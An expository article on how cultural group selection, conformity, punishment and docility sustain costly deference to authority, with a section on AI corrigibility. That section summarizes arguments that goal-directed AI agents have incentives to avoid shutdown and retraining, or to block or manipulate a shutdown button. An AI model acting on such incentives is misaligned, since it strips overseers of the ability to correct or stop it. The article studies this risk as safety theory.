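# Cultural group selection and the stability of internalized deference to authority

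## Why costly deference is a puzzle for evolution

Cultural group selection occurs when culturally learned traits spread because the groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. Anthropologists and biologists use the idea to explain why people cooperate on a large scale with strangers. It is part of a wider theory, gene-culture coevolution, in which culture affects which genes natural selection favours and genes affect what people learn. These theories also try to explain why people obey rules and leaders when disobeying would benefit them, even when nobody is watching. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems to accept human correction and want the effect to last.

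### Deference that pays and deference that costs

Take a driver who comes to a red light at three in the morning. The road is empty, there is no camera and he is late. If he waits, he shows deference: he lets another party's instruction, rule or correction settle what he does, even though his own judgement or interest points elsewhere. Since the rule comes from the state, this is also obedience, which means deference to a direct order or stated rule from an authority. Conformity is something else. A driver who waits only because the three cars ahead of him are waiting has adopted what most others do, and he would do so whether or not any law told him to. The man on the empty road has probably internalized the rule. Internalization means coming to follow a norm as an end in itself, and not only to gain rewards or avoid sanctions. (Probably, because he may just have overestimated the chance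 of a hidden police car.)

Most deference needs no special explanation, because it benefits the person who defers. A driver stops at a red light at noon so that a lorry does not hit him. An apprentice who does as the master says without knowing why usually learns the trade faster. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, made the same point about animals: most social behaviour benefits the animal that performs it, and even a bird that gives a warning cry probably benefits overall, despite drawing the predator's attention. Deference is harder to explain when it leaves a person worse off, even after counting its effects on his reputation and his risk of punishment. One example is a soldier who holds his post when he could slip away unseen. Campbell's examples of human self-sacrifice ranged from military suicide squads and celibate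 priesthoods to ordinary honesty and promise keeping, where these lower a person's chances of having children.

Natural selection ought to make it rare for people to defer to authority at their own expense. Darwin illustrated the difficulty with war in *The Descent of Man* (1871). The men most willing to risk their lives for the tribe would die in larger numbers than the rest, and a man who died rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character. The American biologist George C. Williams gave the argument its modern form in the 1960s, and Campbell restated it for psychologists. A self-sacrificing trait that benefits the whole group also benefits members who lack it, but only those who have it make the sacrifice. The others therefore leave more offspring in every generation, until little more than new mutation maintains the trait.

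Biologists can explain some kinds of self-sacrifice well, but their explanations fit humans poorly. An animal can spread its own genes by helping a full sibling, provided the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. More distant relatives must gain even more, and people defer to officials who are unrelated to them. Ants and termites sacrifice themselves for their group far more than any monkey does. They can do so because their workers and soldiers are sterile, so a soldier ant that runs away has no more offspring than one that stands and dies. People who cooperate also compete to reproduce, a predicament that Campbell called "genetic competition among the cooperators".

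Replacing genes with learned habits does not by itself solve the problem. If people copy whoever is doing best, and the person who quietly breaks the rule is doing best, they will copy the rule-breaker. If they work out for themselves what benefits them, they will start breaking the rule sooner. Both are forms of individual-level optimization, which here means any process that favours what benefits the individual agent. Other examples are natural selection within a group and, for an AI system, reward for completed tasks.

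### Selection within and between groups

A trait can still become less common within every group while becoming more common overall. Suppose each person's fitness is 1, plus 0.5 times the share of people in his group who defer, minus 0.1 if he defers himself. Fitness here is the number of people in the next generation who get their trait from him, as his children or, for a learned habit, as his imitators. The 0.5 represents a group's gains from having orderly members, such as fewer quarrels and better defence. Two groups have 100 members each.

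| | Deferring at the start | Fitness of those who defer | Fitness of the rest | Next generation | Deferring in the next generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 104 + 28 = 132 | 78.8% |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 20 + 88 = 108 | 18.5% |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | | | 124 + 116 = 240 | 51.7% |

The share of people who defer falls in both groups, because a person who does not defer does better by 0.1 in either one. The overall share still rises, from 50% to 51.7%, because most of the people who defer live in Group A, which grows by 32% while Group B grows by 8%. This rise depends on the difference between the groups. If both start at 50%, each grows by 20% and the overall share falls to 47.9%.

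The gain is also temporary. If the same rule continues to apply and nobody moves between the groups, the overall share peaks at about 59% after eight generations. By then more than four fifths of the population belongs to Group A, so its faster growth can add little more, and the steady loss inside it brings the overall share down. Williams raised both difficulties against earlier biologists who had relied on group selection. He argued that sizeable groups have no obvious way of coming to differ in a self-sacrificing gene, since selection inside each group works against it, and that if they did come to differ, selection inside the groups would soon remove the difference.

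George Price, an American who worked on population genetics in London, published the general form of this reasoning in the early 1970s. In words, the change in a trait across a whole population is the sum of two parts: the extent to which groups with more of the trait grow faster, and the average change inside the groups. In symbols:

W Δp = Cov(w_g, p_g) + E(w_g Δp_g)

Here p is the share of the whole population that defers, Δp is its change over one generation, and W is average fitness. For each group g, p_g is the share that defers, Δp_g is the change in that share, and w_g is the group's average fitness. Cov is the covariance across groups, which is positive when groups with more deference also grow faster. E is the average across groups. If groups differ in size, both Cov and E must give larger groups more weight. In the example, the first term is 0.036 and the second is −0.016. Their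 sum, 0.020, divided by the average fitness of 1.2, gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points. When both groups start at 50%, the first term is zero, so only the loss in the second term remains.

The equation is an identity that holds for any process of selection, and it predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses. It is useful here because it shows how much groups must differ for the argument to work. Under the fitness rule above, deference spreads when differences between groups make up more than 20% of all the variation in the population (the cost of 0.1 divided by the benefit of 0.5). In the table they make up 36%, so deference spreads.

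### Why culture can keep groups different

Migration easily pushes that figure below the threshold. Suppose that, before anyone reproduces, 15 people chosen at random leave each group for the other. The shares become 71% and 29%, differences between groups make up about 18% of the variation, and the overall share falls to 49.8% in the next generation. Real neighbouring groups exchange people and intermarry all the time. Migrants carry their genes with them unchanged, so even modest movement, if it continues, makes the groups genetically alike.

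Customs need not work that way, because migrants can adopt new ones. If the 15 newcomers take up deference in the proportion they find around them, the groups return to 80% and 20%, and deference spreads again. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2014) lists seven mechanisms that keep groups culturally distinct. These include conformist transmission, in which people copy the majority more often than its frequency alone would predict, and the punishment of those who deviate. Many customs benefit people only where others share them, so two groups in the same surroundings can settle on different customs and keep them. Learners use dialect and other badges of membership to decide whom to imitate. Outsiders have trouble borrowing complicated institutions, since even insiders may not fully understand how they work.

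Given such differences, a custom that helps its group can spread slowly, as the group outgrows or defeats others. It can also spread when members of struggling groups copy the successful one or move to it. Copying and moving require no deaths or extra births, so they can act much faster than selection on genes. But Richerson and colleagues also point out that all of these routes reduce the differences they depend on. Researchers therefore need to measure whether enough variation survives between real groups, rather than assume it does.

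The idea that competition between groups partly explains obedience goes back to Darwin, who listed "patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage, and sympathy" as the qualities that would make a tribe victorious. He took from the journalist Walter Bagehot the argument that obedience is valuable because any form of government is better than none. The historian Piers Hale, in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, presents Darwin's appeal to the selection of groups as a reply to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for human morality. Nearly a century later, in *The Ethical Animal*, the British biologist C. H. Waddington (1960) treated social teaching as a second method of evolution beside the biological one. In passages that the zoologist Alister Hardy quoted in his lecture *The Biological Background*, Waddington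 argued that this method works only if the infant becomes an "authority acceptor", ready to believe what others tell it. His claim was mainly about accepting teaching, not obeying rulers. He gave upbringing a large part in this readiness, though the physician Crombie (1966) soon paraphrased it as a genetically determined mechanism in the young. Campbell then connected the readiness to accept authority with the success of groups. He argued in 1975 that conformity and obedience to authority preserve customs that have worked, because people follow them without checking whether a custom is useful. Harmful customs survive in the same way. Herbert Simon later called a similar readiness docility. Campbell warned his audience that his argument was speculation and that few evolutionary biologists accepted it. In *A Naturalistic Theory of Archaic Moral Orders*, Campbell (1991) added a process his account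 had lacked, conformist transmission, which makes people alike within a group and leaves groups different from one another.

### Corrigibility

In AI research the nearest relative of deference is corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term in 2014 with a colleague from Oxford. Their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), applies it to a system that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent has reasons by default to resist being shut down or given new preferences. The philosopher David Thorstad lists their four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off,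 does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. The last condition requires something like inheritance, since the disposition has to survive changes in the system.

Two MIRI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that such a disposition is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with what makes a system good at reaching goals. The post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their argument from the online material for their 2025 book. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and keeps that goal, so an agent that plans well has a reason to avoid shutdown and retraining. Skill at solving problems is largely skill at getting around obstacles, and an overseer's restriction is an obstacle, so training that strengthens this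 skill should tend to weaken deference. It is also hard to write an exception into the agent's goals. Suppose that the agent maximizes one score until someone presses a button, and then a different score that rewards shutting down. If it pursues only the first score before the button is pressed, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers combine the two scores into a single goal, it prefers whichever is easier to satisfy, and so has a reason either to block the button or to get someone to press it. Scaling the scores to be equally attractive helps only until the agent's prospects change. Thorstad objects that an agent's goals might include respect for human preferences, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal.

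The argument resembles Williams's. In both, a process that rewards an individual agent's results weakens its disposition to hold back when told to. Yet many people do stop at the empty crossing, and theories of cultural group selection offer an explanation of how their disposition has survived this pressure. An AI model faces a similar pressure in later training, meaning any training applied after developers have instilled a disposition, such as reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks. It may also face something like selection between groups. Developers keep or drop whole lineages, which are families of copies or versions that share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or descend from one another, and they might drop the ones that resist correction. Could mechanisms like those that sustain human deference keep an AI system's deference to its overseers stable under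 further training, competition and selection, or do they depend on features unique to human groups?

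## Models of conformity, punishment and competition between groups

In the two-group example, deference became less common inside both groups in every generation, and the faster growth of Group A only postponed the decline. Later models add forces inside the group, chiefly conformist transmission and punishment, that can maintain a costly norm once most people follow it. Competition between groups then only has to favour one self-maintaining norm over another, rather than offset a constant decline within each group.

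### Copying the majority

The standard model of conformist transmission comes from a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial, derives it step by step. Each learner looks at three people picked at random. If all three follow a norm he adopts it, and if none does he does not. If two of the three follow it, he adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one does, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. The number D measures how strongly he favours the majority: at D = 0 he copies each behaviour in proportion to how often he sees it, and at D = 1 he always sides with the two against the one. Averaging over every possible trio gives

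p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the share of people who follow the norm now and p' the share after one round of learning. The term 2p − 1 is positive above one half and negative below it, so whichever behaviour starts in the majority ends up universal.

Ordinary conformity, in which people are more likely to do something the more often they see it, may leave the share of each behavior unchanged. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* uses the term "hyper-conformity" for disproportionate conformity, because only that kind automatically makes groups uniform internally and different from one another. In *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) proved that the most common variant takes over with any number of role models and variants, as long as learners always favor the more common variants. If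 learners conform to some majorities but go against others, mixed populations can persist.

A costly norm also faces a pull in the other direction, because people copy those who do well, and rule-breakers do slightly better. Let s be the strength of that pull. Then

p' = p + p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) − s]

and the norm gains ground only when D(2p − 1) is greater than s, which means when p is above

p* = (1 + s/D)/2.

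If, for illustration, D = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 80% passes 95% after about thirty rounds of learning, and one that starts at 70% falls to 5% in about the same time. Two neighbouring groups with the same temptations can therefore settle at opposite extremes and stay there. But if s is as large as D, no majority is large enough to keep the norm from dying out.

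Conformist copying by itself can thus protect only norms that require fairly small sacrifices. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) gave the tendency to copy the majority a weight α and the tendency to copy the successful a weight 1 − α. They found that, without punishment for those who failed to contribute to a common good, people would go on contributing only if α exceeded one half. Henrich and Boyd think this very unlikely, because people who conformed that strongly would never adopt a useful invention, and their culture would stop changing.

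### Why punishing costs little once most people comply

Punishment can leave people better off following a rule than breaking it. But a person who follows the rule and leaves enforcement to others, known as a second-order free rider, does better than one who enforces it. Once free riders replace the enforcers, punishment stops, and people soon stop following the rule. Adding people who punish non-punishers only recreates the problem, because those who leave that punishment to others also do better than those who carry it out.

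Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson found a partial solution in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). In their model, cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 0.2 however many others cooperate. Punishing lowers it by 0.2 multiplied by the share of defectors in the group, so punishers lose little when defection is rare. A punisher loses 0.1 if half the group defects, but only 0.004, a fiftieth of the loss from cooperating, if 2% defect by mistake. A defector loses 0.8 multiplied by the share of punishers, so defecting is worse than cooperating once more than a quarter of the group punishes.

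The modellers simulated 128 groups and varied group size from 4 to 256. One group started with only punishers and the others with only defectors. People copied those who were doing better, usually from their own group. Occasionally two groups fought. The one with fewer defectors was more likely to win, and the winners replaced the losers. Without punishment, this competition kept cooperation common only in quite small groups, but adding punishment kept it common in much larger ones. This advantage vanished when punishers lost as much payoff with few defectors as with many, which confirms that it depended on punishers losing less as defectors became rarer.

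Cooperation still depended on competition between groups. Because people make mistakes, there is always someone to punish, so punishers always do slightly worse than those who cooperate without punishing. In an isolated group, punishers become rarer and only defection lasts. Frequent mixing between groups had much the same effect because it removed the differences on which the competition depended.

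In Henrich and Boyd's model, a weak tendency to copy the majority can sustain punishment. Some people punish defectors, some punish those who fail to punish defectors, and so on. When nearly everyone intends to comply, a person has to punish a non-punisher only if someone defects by mistake and someone else then mistakenly fails to punish them. Each higher level requires one more mistake, so people gain less by shirking at that level. The tendency to copy the majority does not weaken in the same way, so even if it is slight, at some level it outweighs the gain from shirking and people keep punishing. People at the level below are then better off punishing too, and so on down to the original rule.

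The weight α that conformist copying needs at level i is roughly

α_i ≈ (eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i−1)

where N is the size of the group, e the rate of mistakes, φ the cost of punishing someone and ρ the cost of being punished. In a group of 20 where people slip 1% of the time and punishing costs half as much as being punished, α must be about 0.005 at the first level, 0.001 at the second and 0.0002 at the third. Without punishment it had to exceed 0.5.

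The claim that any amount of conformist copying is enough holds only if e is smaller than 1/N, so that the whole group makes fewer than one mistake per round on average. A small village might meet this condition, but an army of ten thousand could not, and there the extra levels stop helping. The model also has every punisher punish every defector, which is hard to imagine in a large society.

Conformity and punishment can also sustain a rule together when neither is enough alone. If the penalties for breaking a rule don't outweigh what people gain by breaking it, a moderate tendency to copy the majority can make up the difference. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of the penalties would lead them to pay, and why they wait in line. This resembles the case of the driver at the empty crossing, except that the model's taxpayer only copies other taxpayers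 and need not value the rule for its own sake.

### The same forces can stabilize harmful norms

None of this depends on the norm being useful. In Henrich and Boyd's model, when a share p₁ of the group punishes defectors, a person who cooperates does better than one who defects by

(1 − e)[N p₁ ρ(1 − e) − C]

where C is the cost of cooperating. The benefit that cooperation brings to the group does not appear in the formula, because everyone shares it equally whether or not he contributed. It could be zero, or the practice could do harm, and the norm would be just as stable. Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, extend the point to reputation and other incentives: whatever can sustain this kind of cooperation can sustain any other behaviour that costs the individual as much. Boyd and Richerson had already put it into the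 title of a 1992 paper, on how punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)" in sizable groups.

These mechanisms favour whatever is customary in a group, whether that is obedience or defiance. If nearly everyone in a village obeys an official who tells them to plant a crop that keeps failing, and neighbours punish anyone who refuses, obedience survives even though the village goes hungry. If people in another village shun anyone who cooperates with officials, defiance survives even when the order is to repair a dyke. In both villages, the person who breaks with local custom comes off worse. AI agents that enforced rules on one another could also get stuck with harmful customs. *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, by Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, mentions real cases of harmful customs: food taboos, genital cutting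 and eating the brains of dead relatives.

Punishment and conformity also cannot start a norm that requires personal sacrifice. A lone punisher faces many defectors and loses a lot by punishing them, and conformist learners ignore rare behaviour. Chudek and Henrich therefore suggest that such norms begin by chance, or when an admired leader sets the custom in a small founding group that later grows.

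### How groups come to have one norm and not another

If many norms can sustain themselves, something else must explain why some are more widespread than others. Chudek and colleagues doubt the common assumption in economics that sensible people usually foresee which norm would be best for everyone and settle on it. People are bad at predicting the results of complicated arrangements, leaders and coalitions push for what suits them, and many institutions hurt the societies that keep them. Chance plays some part, since a run of accidents can move a society from one stable norm to another. Such accidents also give groups different norms, and competition between groups can then act on those differences.

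Such competition between groups works more easily than the group selection George Williams criticized, because each group maintains its own norm and the differences can last long enough for slow or occasional contests to affect which norms spread.

Conquest and imitation work on those differences in separate ways. Conquerors may kill, scatter or absorb the losers, so a norm that nearly everybody in the defeated group followed can disappear all at once. Conquest spreads whatever norms win wars, and these may include a readiness to obey commanders that is ruinous for the soldiers. Imitation leaves the other group intact and favours norms that make people visibly well off, since Henrich and Boyd expect learners to copy neighbours who are richer on average. A norm of obedience that won battles but impoverished everyone would therefore spread by conquest but rarely by imitation.

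To spread by imitation, a norm also has to pass the threshold in the group that receives it. With the same illustrative figures, D = 0.2 and s = 0.1, consider a group in which nobody follows the norm. If 4% of those without it pick it up each round from a neighbouring group where everyone has it, the norm stalls at about 17%. To take over, it needs almost 6% a round. A group in which everyone follows the norm will lose it if slightly more than 0.6% of followers a round start copying outsiders who ignore it. Imitation therefore spreads this norm only if the rate of copying in its favour is about nine times the rate against it. Punishment makes this much easier. If it cuts the gain from breaking the rule to 0.01, the rates needed to establish and remove the norm become about 2.8% and 2.3%, and a slight advantage in prosperity might be enough for the norm to spread.

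Competition between groups can favour helpful norms, but only insofar as they help a group win, grow or attract imitators. Struggles inside the group can work against this. Chudek and colleagues note that powerful elites can establish norms that mostly benefit themselves and maintain them by force.

### Would people evolve to copy the majority?

Some theorists doubt that natural selection would produce conformist learners, because every improvement starts out rare and a strict conformist would reject it. Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, modelled learners who weigh both how common a practice is and how beneficial it seems. Moderate conformity could evolve among them because it kept bad practices from spreading but still let good ones take over. According to *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, selection in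 other models favours conformist learning where conditions differ from place to place and people move about, or where there are more than two options.

It is also uncertain how much people learn through conformist transmission. Denton and colleagues describe a dispute over its usual signature, an S-shaped curve linking how common a behaviour is to how likely people are to adopt it. Acerbi and colleagues showed in simulations that the same curve can appear when people prefer one option or copy a particular set of individuals. Smaldino and colleagues reran those simulations with assumptions that may be more realistic, and the curve mostly disappeared.

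Another objection is that conformist copying, even if it evolves, hinders self-sacrifice. Lehmann and Feldman (2008) found this in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*. In their model, people helped others far more readily if everyone tended to copy a single leader, whatever the size of the group. Denton, Ram and Feldman (2020), in *Oblique transmission, conformity, and preference in the evolution of altruism*, likewise found that altruism invades a selfish population more easily when learners prefer rare behaviour to common behaviour.

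Much of this is compatible with the threshold model, because conformist copying protects a common norm and suppresses a rare one. With the illustrative figures, a norm that only a handful of people follow shrinks by about 30% a round, compared with 10% without conformist copying. The remaining disagreement is about whether groups stay apart long enough for a norm to become common in at least one of them. In Lehmann and Feldman's model, groups break up and re-form at random every generation, so no group can keep a custom of its own.

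Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) call the effect of conformist learning on group selection a by-product, and defenders do not claim that such learning evolved because it helps groups. Henrich and Boyd go further and say that stable punishment is a side effect, harmful to genetic fitness, of a learning rule that is useful in other parts of life, such as choosing food or a spouse. This reply is weaker if people can easily tell a burdensome duty from a useful technique, because they could then copy the majority on techniques and think for themselves about duties. Henrich and Boyd answer that burdensome duties take too many forms, from irrigation work to voting, for any mental mechanism to pick them out reliably. That is plausible for a child learning how to behave, but less so for an adult filling in a tax return.

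### Kin selection under another name

Another objection is that these models only restate kin selection, the evolution of help between relatives. Richerson and colleagues mention critics who treat cultural group selection as a semantic error. W. D. Hamilton's rule for kin selection is that helping spreads when the helper's loss is less than the recipient's gain multiplied by their relatedness. Lehmann and Feldman apply the same rule to culture. They define cultural relatedness as how well a person's trait predicts the traits of others in the group.

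This is mathematically correct. The 20% threshold in the two-group example (cost divided by benefit) is Hamilton's rule with the share of variation between groups in place of relatedness, so either description gives the same answer.

*Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) used a simulation to show that fast learning can preserve the differences between groups that group selection needs. The simulation had 500 groups of 100 people and two customs, each of which gave a higher payoff where it was already common. Half the groups started with one custom and half with the other, and 2% of the time a learner looked to another group for someone to copy. When people responded only weakly to differences in payoff, mixing soon reduced relatedness within groups to about 0.2. When they responded strongly, it stayed near 0.8,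 even though they looked to other groups just as often. Little of this relatedness came from common descent, because people kept replacing customs copied from other groups with local ones. The simulation did not test whether a beneficial custom would spread, since neither custom benefited the group more than the other.

This kind of relatedness has to be worked out separately for each custom. Collins points out in *The interplay of genetic and cultural evolution* that people who all speak alike may still disagree about whether to give their lives for strangers. Uniform dialect or dress is therefore poor evidence that a group is uniform in its deference.

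Lehmann and his co-authors assumed weak learning or thorough mixing and concluded that culture can make altruism harder to evolve. Boyd and colleagues assumed strong learning and several stable norms and concluded the opposite. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and Boyd and colleagues call the remaining questions "empirical not logical". Models can show that costly deference could survive in a group without a king or a police force, and under what conditions. They can also expose errors, such as the belief that culture automatically helps altruism evolve. But showing that an actual custom of obedience spread this way requires evidence from real groups, including how fast people adopt local norms and how often groups replace or copy one another.

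### Is modest punishment enough?

The most direct challenge comes from evolutionary psychologists who think group selection is unnecessary. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated agents that inherited a tendency to cooperate unprompted and a separate tendency to punish those who did not. Groups had between 5 and 25 members. A punisher lost slightly more than the agent it punished (1 against 0.9), so no agent could gain just by hurting a rival. But agents remembered who had punished them and cooperated whenever that individual was present. A punisher could therefore recover its loss when the agents it had punished later cooperated.

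In a typical run of Krasnow and colleagues' model with groups of five, each agent came to punish a free rider about 20% of the time, so a free rider had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of the other four. Agents cooperated unprompted about 90% of the time. In groups of 20, each agent punished a free rider only about 10% of the time, and total cooperation still reached 90% or more. When Krasnow and colleagues erased the agents' memory of who had punished them, punishment in the typical run fell to almost nothing and unprompted cooperation fell to 2 or 3%. In earlier models, every punisher punished every offender, which exaggerated the burden of enforcement in larger groups.

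The result weakens the claim that only group selection can explain punishment. It also suggests that a habit of cooperating without being told to can evolve because it benefits the individual. But the simulated conditions are very different from those of a citizen obeying a distant state. Any two agents could expect to meet again between 16 and 100 times, which fits a hunting band better than a city. In the runs just described, each contribution cost 1 and returned 0.8 to the contributor, so the net cost was only 0.2, compared with a punishment of 0.9. A soldier who holds his post recovers no such share of what he risks. Differences in the share returned to contributors accounted for about 80% of the variation in unprompted cooperation across all the simulations.

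Krasnow and colleagues also barred agents from punishing those who cooperate. They doubt that real people punish those who cooperate but fail to punish others, an assumption on which the "anything else" result relies. If they are right, harmful norms should be harder to sustain than Boyd and Richerson supposed. But societies enforce food taboos and dress codes that produce no common benefit for a free rider to exploit, and a model in which agents can punish only free riders cannot explain them. It also cannot explain why one people cooperates in war and fishing while its neighbours downstream cooperate only in house-building and ritual, a pattern that Chudek and colleagues cite as a test for any theory of cooperation. Individual advantage may well explain much of the cooperation within a band of 25, but the case for cultural group selection is stronger for obedience to strangers under rules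 that differ from one society to the next.

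## Models of how internalized norms survive selection

In the models so far, people follow a norm because most others do or because their neighbours punish anyone who doesn't. Neither reason fully explains why the driver waits at the empty crossing. Nobody is there to punish him, and if he has internalized the rule, he would wait even if he learned that most drivers go through. He gives up every chance to gain by breaking a rule unseen, so selection ought to favour people who comply only when someone is watching. Several theorists have modelled how a disposition like his could survive anyway.

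### Simon's tax on docility

Simon (1990), in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, assumed that selection acts only on the genes of individuals, the assumption least favourable to self-sacrifice, and asked whether people could still evolve to make sacrifices for unrelated others and expect nothing in return. His answer depends on docility, the readiness to accept teaching and instructions without checking whether following them is beneficial. Human children need years of care, and even adults can rarely get food and shelter without the consent of others. A docile child learns skills that he could never work out alone, as well as the manners and attitudes that make other people willing to help him. Simon's definition of docility includes a readiness to accept commands as well as advice and persuasion.

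Suppose that these lessons give a docile person d more children, on average, than someone who resists teaching. Parents and elders can include among the lessons some duties that cost the learner c children but benefit the population at large. Simon's equations for the number of children are

F_A = X + d − c + b(c)p

F_S = X + b(c)p

F_A applies to docile people, who accept the duties along with everything else, and F_S to people who are not docile. X is the number of children anyone would have without docility or sacrifice, p is the share of docile people, and b(c) is the number of children each docile person's sacrifices add to the population. Everybody shares in those benefits, so b(c)p appears in both equations and the difference between them is d − c. Docile people become more common as long as d exceeds c. Simon called c a tax on the gains from docility.

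For example, let X be 2, d 0.5, c 0.2 and b 0.6, and let a tenth of the population be docile. Docile people then have 2.36 children each and the others 2.06. The docile share rises to 11.3% in the next generation and passes one half after 17 generations. If the duties reduce a docile person's number of children by 0.6 instead of 0.2, docile people have 0.1 fewer children than the others, and docility dies out along with the useful learning it brings.

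Unlike the people who deferred in the two-group example, docile people become more common within their own group even if it has no rivals. Rival groups matter in Simon's account because they affect which duties people teach. With the same figures, a fully docile society has 2.5 children per person if it teaches only useful skills and 2.9 if it also teaches the duties, so societies that teach them should grow faster. A society whose duties helped nobody would have only 2.3, but docility would be just as stable there, because a docile person's advantage over neighbours who are not docile would still be d − c.

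Simon also worked out how heavy the tax should be at each stage. When docile people are rare, most of the benefit of their sacrifices goes to people who make none. If a tenth of the population is docile, a duty increases the number of docile people only if it adds more than ten children to the population for each child that the person performing it forgoes. Once everyone is docile, the duty has to add only slightly more than one. A society can therefore demand more of its members as docility spreads.

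Simon took his examples from modern life. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a person who counted only his own gain would stay at home, yet a society can get people to vote, with little loss of fitness, by teaching them that voting is proper. Employees also often seem more loyal to their organization than their rewards would justify. Simon thought docility could explain this too, which makes the theory relevant to everyday obedience at work.

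### Why people do not refuse the costly lessons

Simon's equations compare only two kinds of people. Someone who accepted the useful lessons and ignored the duties would have X + d + b(c)p children, more than either kind. Simon replied that human rationality is limited, so people can tell useful lessons from duties only very imperfectly. People accept many lessons without testing them. They avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and many believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without having read the medical evidence. Testing every lesson would also take so much effort that it would cancel much of the benefit of docility.

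Simon's equations leave out this effort, but it is easy to add. If sorting the lessons means having k fewer children, a person who sorts them has X + d − k + b(c)p and does better than a docile person only if k is less than c. Docility therefore survives selection only while the tax, c, stays below both d and k. In the example, docile people would lose out to anyone who could identify the duties while giving up fewer than 0.2 children.

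Guilt helps keep people doing a duty even when they recognize it as a sacrifice. Simon stressed that guilt, unlike punishment, works whether or not anyone detects the offence. He conceded that people could gain by pretending to behave properly, but thought their ability to deceive others was probably severely limited. Those limits do little to explain compliance at the empty crossing, where the driver has nobody to deceive, so the explanation there must be guilt or habit.

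Limited rationality explains some duties better than others. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, object that many sacrifices are obvious to the person who makes them. A group hunt takes time, a person who doesn't steal goes without the goods, and a soldier can see that he might die. People who copy others because they are unsure what is best are not unsure about these sacrifices. Docility is thus a good explanation of why a recruit cleans his rifle exactly as the sergeant tells him, since he can't judge whether the procedure matters, but a weaker explanation of why he stays at his post under fire.

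Knudsen (2002), in *Simon's Selection Theory*, examines another assumption, that social organizations know better than individuals. The whole argument depends on it. If a society teaches remedies that don't work, or farming methods suited to a climate that has since changed, d shrinks and may become negative, leaving no gain to tax. Knudsen suggests that Simon's own model can justify the assumption, and proposes a controlled experiment to test Simon's explanation of altruism against Hamilton's theory of kin selection.

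Simon regarded docility as a simpler and more robust explanation than conformist transmission. He argued that if people differ in how strongly they conform, selection will favour those who reject norms that reduce their fitness, until those norms disappear. Docile people persist because they gain more fitness from the useful lessons they accept than they lose from the harmful norms. But if people differ in how well they can tell useful lessons from harmful ones, the same objection applies to docility.

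### Costly norms that ride on useful ones

Simon treated docility as something a person either has or lacks and said little about how it passes from parents to children. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, explicitly modeled both genes and teaching. One gene gives its carriers the capacity to internalize norms, so that shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem help make them comply. The capacity has some biological disadvantage, but this is outweighed because carriers can internalize a norm that benefits them, such as cleanliness, steady work or control of one's temper. Carriers can also internalize an altruistic norm, such as bravery or honesty, which lowers their own fitness by a fraction s. The altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the capacity, which persists because of the useful norm.

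Gintis argues that imitating useful behaviour cannot replace the capacity to internalize norms, because people pursue what they want rather than fitness. Someone who has no wish to save for the winter will not imitate his thrifty neighbour. In his account, human wants evolved too slowly to keep up with the changes that culture made to human life, and internalization changes those wants much faster than genes could.

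Parents alone cannot keep the altruistic norm going, because those who follow it have fewer children. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, had already shown, in a model without genes, that a selfish norm always drives out an altruistic one unless people outside the family also teach the altruistic one. In the 2003 model, schools, churches, rituals and social pressure do this work. When nearly everyone follows the norm, they convert a fraction γ of the children who did not learn it at home. People who lack the norm leave more descendants by a factor of 1/(1 − s), but only a fraction 1 − γ of those descendants remain unconverted. In each generation their numbers therefore change by a factor of

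(1 − γ)/(1 − s)

which is below 1 whenever s is smaller than γ. If the norm costs 5% of fitness and outsiders convert 30% of the children who missed it, people without the norm decline by about a quarter in each generation. If it costs 40%, they increase by about a sixth.

People also drop norms when they see others doing better without them. Let r be the chance that a person who follows the norm and comes across someone better off without it gives it up. The norm then survives only if

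r < (γ − s)/(1 − γ)

With 30% converted, a norm that reduces fitness by 5% can withstand an r of up to 0.36, but one that reduces it by 20% can withstand only 0.14. Gintis uses this condition to suggest why no society has lasted long on the principle that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs. Those who abandon that principle gain too much. He expects people to internalize a sacrifice more easily when it closely resembles something that usually benefits them. Telling the truth is generally prudent, so people can easily come to treat it as a duty even when a lie would be safe and profitable.

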